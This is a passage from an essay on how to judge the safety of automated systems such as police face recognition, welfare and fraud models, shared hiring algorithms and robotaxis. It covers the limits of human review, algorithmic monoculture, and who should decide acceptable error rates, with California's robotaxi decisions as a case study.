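Even so, such a system can produce more wrong matches than a person because it makes so many more comparisons. A detective who wrongly matches 15% of strangers will make one or two mistakes when comparing a suspect's picture with ten photographs. Software that wrongly matches one stranger in a million will make about 19 mistakes when searching 19 million custody photographs. The software is 150,000 times less likely to make a wrong match in each comparison, but it still puts more innocent people under suspicion. Police can use a stricter threshold for a large database, but they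 then miss more suspects.

No detective would have looked through 19 million photographs, so most of the mistakes from this search don't replace human ones. The safer-than-people argument therefore fails here, because there was no comparable human harm to reduce. Police can still defend the search by pointing to the crimes it solves, but that argument is about its benefits rather than its safety.

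### Why a human reviewer is not an independent baseline

Police forces and other deployers often have a person check the machine's output, then treat that person as a separate safeguard. The two checks are independent if the reviewer is no more likely to make a mistake when the machine has made one. Suppose the machine wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 strangers and a reviewer, working alone, would wrongly match 1 in 10. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly match only 1 in 10,000 strangers.

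False matches by face recognition algorithms are unusually hard for people to spot because the wrongly matched people look alike. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of strangers that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. The volunteers missed under 10% of the errors at loose settings and over 20% at strict settings, where only the closest lookalikes remained. Their miss rates at strict settings also varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy.

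A strict threshold is still safer overall. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, 10 million comparisons of strangers produce 10,000 false matches, of which reviewers might miss 850. At a stricter rate of 1 in 100,000, they produce 100, of which reviewers might miss 21. But a police force that tested its reviewers on false matches that are easy to spot would overestimate how many of the hard ones they catch.

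Those volunteers did not know the algorithm's decision, but reviewers in real agencies usually do, which makes them even less independent. In experiments summarised in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people were more accurate when the algorithm was right and less accurate when it was wrong. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people followed the algorithm's answer even after researchers had told them to ignore it.

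Kokje and colleagues tested 94 people with an algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. Its advice improved their average performance, but their odds of answering correctly were about seven times lower when the advice was wrong. Part of that gap is probably because the pairs that fooled the algorithm were also harder for people. In the earlier studies that Kokje and colleagues reviewed, people helped by an algorithm never did better than the algorithm alone.

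Long lists of candidates make examiners less accurate. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes an Australian experiment in which professional examiners who received longer lists made more false identifications and found fewer true matches. Before police in Michigan wrongly arrested Robert Williams, an examiner chose the face that the software had ranked ninth on a list of 243.

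Human judgement adds more when it comes before the algorithm's. Phillips and colleagues had examiners rate each pair without seeing the algorithm's answer, then averaged each examiner's rating with the algorithm's. One examiner combined with the best algorithm typically made no errors, and did better than two examiners together. An agency could do the same by requiring reviewers to record their own view before they see the software's score.

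### Caseworkers and content moderators

Human error rates are much harder to measure at benefits agencies and platforms than in face-matching tests. Researchers running a face-matching test know who is in the photographs, while agencies and platforms usually find out whether a decision was right by asking another member of staff.

Scoring a model by how often it agrees with people can distort the comparison between them. Suppose caseworkers are right 90% of the time and an agency scores models by their agreement with the caseworkers. A perfect model would score 90%, while one that copied many of the caseworkers' mistakes could score 95%, so the agency would buy the less accurate model.

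Amsterdam's welfare pilot came closest to a direct test. The model seems to have been roughly as good as caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, but it led to more investigations, so it could still do more harm than they did. HMRC's child benefit checks give some idea of what experienced staff can add, since a smaller share of the stopped payments were mistakes in HMRC's pilot than in the rollout. However, the two groups of families may have differed, and even in the pilot 39% of the stopped payments were mistakes, which is a poor human baseline.

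Meta's early tests of its newer AI systems are promising evidence that machines moderate content better than review teams when the rules are clear. But reviewers disagree about the right answer when an insult may be a joke between friends, so the error rate in such cases partly depends on whose opinion the company uses as the standard. A fair test would give the same random sample of cases to the model and to several reviewers working separately, then ask a panel that had seen none of their answers to decide each one.

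### When everyone uses the same model

A machine that beats every human decision-maker can still do more damage than they did if many institutions use it. People make different mistakes, so someone wrongly rejected by one employer can try another. If all the employers use the same model, the next one will probably make the same mistake. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) explains a 2021 proof by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even if it beats any alternative available to each firm.

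Suppose a million honest people each apply to ten banks. In one case, each bank uses its own fraud check, and the checks make independent mistakes. In the other, all ten banks share a model with half the error rate.

| | Ten separate checks | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants refused by each bank | 1% | 0.5% |
| Wrongful refusals in total | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| People refused at least once | 96,000 | 5,000 |
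| People refused by all ten banks | Practically none | 5,000 |

The shared model is better on every measure except the last, but it leaves 5,000 honest people without a bank account. Each bank could truthfully say it had halved its error rate. In reality, the errors of separate checks would also overlap because the checks rely on similar records, so the contrast would be less extreme.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this pattern in about 4 million job applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Applicants could usually play only once every 330 days, so their applications to different jobs in that period relied on the same results. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendations. If every position had independently rejected half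 its applicants, more than the actual average of 42%, only about 0.1% would have got none.

The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a vendor, because the experimenters designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and separate recruiters would also tend to reject the weakest. The data also don't show which rejections were mistakes. But when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, so people rejected everywhere they applied could have passed elsewhere if they had known where to apply.

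Raghavan has since argued that the worry is often overstated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. An applicant who comes second at one firm may come first at the next, because the winner has already been hired. They think a better objection is that a single algorithm loses information that several different ones would provide, though a developer could recover some of it by combining them.

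Their argument about numbers is convincing for jobs, but it depends on a fixed number of places. As they acknowledge, a shared algorithm excludes more people if each firm accepts everyone above a set score. Fraud checks, account bans and police watchlists work more like that, because clearing one innocent person doesn't require the institution to accuse another. In those cases, someone a shared model wrongly flags needs a way to get a decision from a person who can't see the model's score.

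## Who should decide: companies, officials, courts or the people exposed

A robotaxi company, a regulator and a cyclist can agree on how often the company's cars crash and still disagree about whether the cars should be on the road. Koopman has said that the number one ethical issue in deploying self-driving cars is who decides that they are "safe enough", and on what data. If the question were purely technical, the best people to decide would be those who know most about the cars.

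### Whether experts can settle it

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

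Suppose a new robotaxi company's cars have been in two fatal crashes over a distance in which average drivers would have been in six. Average drivers would do that well by luck about 6% of the time. An analyst who uses the customary 5% cut-off will report that the company hasn't shown its cars to be safer, while one who uses 10% will report from the same data that it has. The stricter cut-off keeps more of the dangerous fleets off the road, but also more of the safe ones, so choosing a cut-off involves the same kind of trade-off as setting a fraud model's threshold.

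Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. A doctor vaccinating a child and a vet vaccinating a monkey may need different degrees of assurance that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus, so no single verdict from the laboratory would suit them both. The cost rule for thresholds divides the work in the same way, with an analyst supplying the probability and somebody else deciding how bad each error would be.

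Rudner had anticipated this reply, and said that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the evidence supports that figure. Jeffrey could fairly answer that being 90% confident of something is different from accepting a second hypothesis about one's confidence. Heather Douglas argued more convincingly in 2000 that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In studies of rats exposed to dioxin, pathologists who examined the same liver slides counted different numbers of tumours. If a pathologist tends to call borderline slides harmless, the chemical will look safer to everyone who later uses the results.

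Crash statistics depend on many choices that researchers make. Teoh and colleagues had to decide whether to count crashes that a reasonable person would only "maybe" have reported. One estimate of human drivers' rate of injury crashes in San Francisco is 1.88 per million miles and another is 6.71, mostly because they cover different streets. If a minister receives a single probability that robotaxis are safer, researchers have already made these choices for the minister.

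Jeffrey's advice is still worth following as far as possible, because researchers can publish results under several assumptions and let others choose among them. But they can't publish every combination, and picking the important ones takes judgement about which mistakes matter. So experts can't settle the question with expertise alone. Whose values they should use is still unresolved, and the public can't reasonably vote on every borderline crash.

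### Companies and standards committees

The developer has the best information, including near misses that never appear in a police report, and it can withdraw a bad update within hours. It also has reason to be careful, since one crash can destroy the business. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

However, the developer earns money from every extra trip and bears only part of the harm. It also controls much of the evidence. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in October 2023, the company sent federal regulators a report that left out the dragging. It later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Public agencies don't earn fares, but they can also gain from errors that fall on others, as when British police chiefs lowered their match threshold again to recover lost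 leads. A company should be free to decide that its cars aren't ready, but someone outside the company should be able to overrule a decision to deploy them.

Committees that write technical standards are less dependent on any one company. Their engineers can specify, for example, how to test whether a car detects a child behind a parked van, which few politicians could do. But many members are paid by employers in the industry, and a pedestrians' charity can rarely spare somebody for years of meetings. Outsiders may also struggle to read the standards. Standards bodies sold four product safety standards that had become part of EU law, and in 2024 the EU Court of Justice had to order the European Commission to release them. These committees are well suited to deciding how to measure a risk, but their members have no special authority to decide how much of it pedestrians should bear.

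### Ministers, regulators and legislatures

A regulator can demand data from every company and act before anyone gets hurt. A minister with powers like those in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act can do the same, and has to answer to Parliament. But both can come under pressure from a government that wants investment. Regulators also often deal with the companies every week but meet bystanders only at public hearings, and their legal powers may cover only part of the problem.

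Legislatures have the strongest claim to speak for everyone, since they debate in public and voters can remove their members. But they are slow and usually pass general rules that leave the error rate to somebody else. Germany's 15-second rule for video extracts is unusually specific. A legislature can also impose risks on a minority democratically. The second version of the fraud check on bank accounts might well win a vote because only 1% of people bear its risk. Those people would need rights that a majority can't easily remove, and somewhere to enforce them.

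### Courts and juries

Courts let one injured person make a powerful organisation explain itself. In 2019 a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system went through a junction in Florida and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for his phone. In August 2025 a Miami jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million. During the case, a forensic expert working for the victims recovered crash data that Tesla had said it couldn't find.

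A jury is also the only one of these deciders made up of ordinary people who might have been standing at that junction. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash. Jurors see the person who died and not the people the software may have saved, and an award of damages doesn't establish what crash rate would be acceptable. Judges who review a public body's decision usually avoid that question too, as the High Court did when it upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. Courts are therefore well placed to check the other deciders' decisions, but poorly placed to set the acceptable rate themselves.

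### California's robotaxis

California has tested this division of labour more than anywhere else. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether companies may charge passengers for rides, and cities have very little say.

On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The vote followed six and a half hours of public comment (Mission Local, 2023). The city's transport and safety agencies and many residents opposed the expansion, according to Reuters' *California agency approves San Francisco robotaxi expansion amid heavy opposition* (2023). The fire department had recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars obstructing its crews.

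Residents did not all agree. WardsAuto quotes a gender-nonconforming speaker whom human drivers had left at the side of the street, and who thought people discriminated far more than computers. Anyone who claims to speak for "the people exposed" has to include those who expect to be safer with the cars around.

The commission was formally deciding only whether Waymo and Cruise could charge for driverless rides. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) explains that both companies could already give free ones at all hours. But fares make a large fleet worth running, and Mission Local expected hundreds or even thousands more cars. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog accused the commissioners of passing responsibility for safety to the DMV. It also objected that John Reynolds, one of the three who voted in favour, was a former Cruise lawyer.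 Reynolds said the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but that he believed in their potential to make roads safer.

In Rudner's terms, the commission required less evidence to approve the expansion than to refuse it. San Francisco asked it to suspend the decision, warning of "serious harm", but the expansion went ahead. Eight days after the vote, following a collision between a Cruise car and a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed. The crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian happened on 2 October, less than eight weeks after the vote. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information.

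These events only partly support the city's case. Its agencies had complained mainly about stalled cars and blocked fire engines, and the crash began when a human driver knocked the woman into the Cruise car's path. A city veto would probably also have kept out Waymo, whose cars have since crashed less often than human drivers in San Francisco. The stronger criticism is that the commission approved both companies together without the evidence it needed to tell them apart.

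Three years later the DMV stopped Waymo from using freeways. Waymo's cars had driven into active construction zones in May 2026, and the company paused its freeway service, made changes and gradually brought it back from late July. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three Waymo cars entered another closure on 5 November, on Route 101 near Burlingame. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, a driver filmed another Waymo trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV's order took effect on 11 November.

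| Date | Who decided | Decision | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Utilities commission | Cruise and Waymo may charge fares at all hours | Company records and public comment, but no comparison with human drivers |
| October 2023 | DMV | Cruise must stop driverless driving | One severe injury and an incomplete account of it |
| November 2026 | DMV | Waymo must stay off freeways | Repeated entry into construction zones, with no injuries |

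The DMV acted on far less harm in 2026 than in 2023. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes its reason, an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated incursions into places with workers and equipment. Waymo could point to 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, but that average is weak evidence of what happens when a car enters a closed lane full of people. The DMV had also tried a milder response, and the fault had come back. Waiting for a death to provide better evidence would have left road workers at risk.

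The bar may itself cause some injuries, since some passengers will now travel on the same freeways with human drivers. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, so outsiders can't tell whether the bar will prevent more injuries than it causes. That would be a serious objection to a permanent ban, but it is weaker here because the bar ends when Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem, and the company is best able to produce that evidence. Waymo also voluntarily paused driverless freeway rides in other states.

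The DMV could stop a fleet, the commission could refuse to let it charge fares, and the company could pause service at any time. San Francisco could object, but the road workers on Route 101 had no formal part in these decisions, although the DMV acted partly for their sake.

### What people say when researchers ask

Officials who can't consult every bystander often turn to surveys. The best-known result is an inference from survey answers that people want self-driving cars to be four or five times as safe as human drivers. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) gave 499 people a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked how acceptable each was. Half considered human-driven cars and half considered self-driving ones. No participant stated the four-to-five-times figure; the researchers calculated how much lower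 the risk from self-driving cars had to be for the same share of people to accept it. The participants were a convenience sample from the Chinese city of Tianjin, according to *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), a summary from the Society for Risk Analysis.

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey in South Korea and found a similar ratio for deaths, although the Chinese ratio for injuries was only 2.4. They also compared the answers with the real death rate.

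| Yearly road deaths per 100,000 people | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 8.5 | 18.8 |
| Half of participants would accept from human drivers | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Half of participants would accept from self-driving cars | 0.22 | 0.05 |

By this measure, half of the Chinese participants would accept self-driving cars only if the risk of death were about 376 times lower than it is on Chinese roads now, and human drivers only if it were about 90 times lower. Most of the improvement they demand therefore reflects dissatisfaction with existing roads, and they want self-driving cars to be about four times safer than the human drivers they would accept. This fits the 1978 survey by Fischhoff and colleagues and adds to the evidence that people haven't accepted the human death rate. The exact figures are less reliable, because few people have a settled view on the difference between one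 death in a million and one in ten million.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan's 2021 paper *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* examines why people demand so much safety from self-driving cars. Three studies with 4,566 people in total tested two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine even when it does as well as a person. The other is people's tendency to think they are better than average. In the first study, the typical American participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, and those who rated their own driving most highly demanded the most from the software. The researchers also found that these biases were hard to correct.

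This result doesn't justify dismissing what bystanders want. Shariff and colleagues asked people how safe a self-driving car had to be before they would ride in it, which is a question for customers. Someone who overrates their own driving may wrongly refuse to let the car drive. But a pedestrian is exposed to either a stranger's driving or the software's, and overrating their own driving gives them no reason to prefer the stranger's. Pedestrians may also distrust software too much, but a study of willingness to ride can't measure that.

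Britain's Department for Transport commissioned workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk to inform its draft safety principles for self-driving vehicles. Drivers and non-drivers met separately, heard from an expert and used scenarios to discuss the "careful and competent driver" standard. The department's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that participants thought the government should set the standard, were wary of letting developers assess themselves, and most trusted independent certification and real-world safety results.

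Many participants found "careful and competent" vague, and one complained that there were "15 different opinions about what it means". They accepted the benchmark once they understood that it was higher than the standard of the average driver. The researchers had shown them a picture of careful and competent driving as a "golden standard", and acknowledge that this may have raised support more than the term alone would have. The researchers recommend defining the benchmark as the standard of only the very best drivers. The draft principles don't guarantee that standard, so some participants may have endorsed something stricter than the government is proposing.

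Separating the groups was useful because most drivers thought most British drivers were careful and competent, while none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Some non-drivers said they felt unsafe on their local roads. But the researchers had trouble recruiting non-drivers in Norfolk, partly because the venue was hard to reach for people who depend on walking and buses.

### What officials can conclude from the answers

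A survey can show a government that many people object to a risk, and a workshop can uncover reasons that officials had missed, but neither gives anyone permission to impose the risk. If 70% of a sample would accept cameras with a false alert rate of 1 in 1,000, they have answered only for themselves, and the 30% who wouldn't accept it will be exposed to the same risk.

Averages can also hide the views of the people with most at stake. Britain's evidence on police facial recognition includes a survey of 3,920 adults and a public dialogue. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. But if it matched the population of England and Wales, it would include only about 157 black people, and the margin for their answers would be about 8 points. Even if all of them objected, the overall result would move by just 4 points. A public dialogue can recruit more people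 from groups with higher rates of false matches and give them time to discuss thresholds, which a question about whether police should use the technology at all doesn't cover.

Some social scientists criticize research on public attitudes at a more basic level, saying it treats citizens as future customers. Companies and officials ask what would make people trust the technology, then use the answers to improve their marketing or public information. The British workshops were partly open to this criticism, since they recommended more research on how to communicate the benchmark. They also took place after Parliament set the legal minimum in 2024, so participants could comment on what its wording meant but not choose a different standard.

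Asking people can be useful, and the criticism goes too far if it implies otherwise. The workshops clearly found that people don't trust manufacturers' own safety claims, a result companies would not have liked. A fair test of any consultation is whether the organisers say in advance which decisions the answers could change, because if they can't name one, they are doing market research.

### Giving exposed people some power

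The people exposed to a system have the best claim to a say, since they bear the harm and often notice problems first. But they are hard to organise, because nobody knows beforehand which pedestrian a car will hit, and bystanders disagree, as San Francisco's hearing showed. Proposals to give them power therefore usually rely on someone to act for them.

Local approval currently has the most support of any proposal in California. In September 2026, San Diego's council unanimously urged the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). The resolution, which has no legal force, also asked for local control over the deployment of artificial intelligence (Giraudet, 2026, *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles*). Local officials repeated the request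 after the freeway bar and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports the insurance institute's estimates that Waymo's percentage advantage over human drivers was about twice as large in Los Angeles and Phoenix as in San Francisco. A council could reasonably want to see its own city's figure. But cars cross city boundaries, and a council elected by residents could exclude a service that disabled visitors rely on. The state could keep the power to set minimum safety standards and let cities impose conditions near schools, fire stations and tram stops. That would give cities control over the hazards they know best without letting each one ban the cars.

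San Francisco has tried local approval for surveillance technology. In 2019 it banned its police from using facial recognition and required elected supervisors to approve other surveillance tools. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers had sometimes asked other police forces to run face searches for them. That March, the city's voters passed a measure that let police try new surveillance technology for up to a year before getting a policy approved. Police could therefore get around the rule, and voters who cared more about crime loosened it. The vote is a weakness of local approval only if one assumes that local people will always choose the lower risk.

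Communities with a veto sometimes accept the risk. Finnish law lets a municipality reject a nuclear waste repository, and in 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20–7 to accept one. Eurajoki was an unusually willing host because it already had nuclear power stations and stood to gain tax revenue. But Posiva, the waste company that proposed the site, could not build without the council's consent, so Eurajoki was in a stronger position than San Francisco in 2023.

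Published error limits would help people who have no council to represent them. A police force could announce that it will switch off its cameras if false alerts exceed 1 in 100,000 faces over six months. At that rate, the Met would have been allowed about 31 false alerts in 2024–25, compared with roughly 3,150 under the national guideline. It had ten, so it would have met the stricter limit. The six-month period matters because a single false alert on a day with 3,500 faces would break a limit applied daily. Amsterdam's welfare pilot shows that an agency can define success beforehand and stop when it falls short. But the city did not have to stop, and a limit protects people much better if an outside body can enforce it.

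Seats on oversight bodies give bystanders information, but often little control. Amsterdam consulted a council about the same model, and its members included benefit recipients and their advocates. They objected, but the city went ahead with the pilot, according to MIT Technology Review's 2025 account. The members could only advise. The power to delay the pilot until the city answered their objections in writing would have given them real influence without a permanent veto. Representatives are easier to choose for benefit claimants, who have organisations of their own, than for pedestrians, who include nearly everyone.

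Automatic compensation requires the least effort from the people harmed. British broadband companies have run a voluntary scheme since 2019 that compensates customers for slow repairs without requiring a claim. Before it began, the regulator Ofcom estimated that customers received compensation in only about one in seven cases. If HMRC had automatically paid £100 to each of the 14,156 parents whose child benefit it wrongly stopped, it would have spent about £1.4 million instead of £3,200. That is small compared with the £60 million it expects to save, but the prospect of paying it might have led someone at the planning workshop to ask how many payments would be wrongly stopped.

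The scheme would also give an agency a new reason not to find its own mistakes. A broadband fault shows up on the network, but an agency can't tell a wrongly accused claimant who gives up from a guilty one. An independent auditor would therefore need to recheck a random sample of closed cases, including those where the claimant never replied. When the auditor found errors, the agency would have to reopen similar cases.
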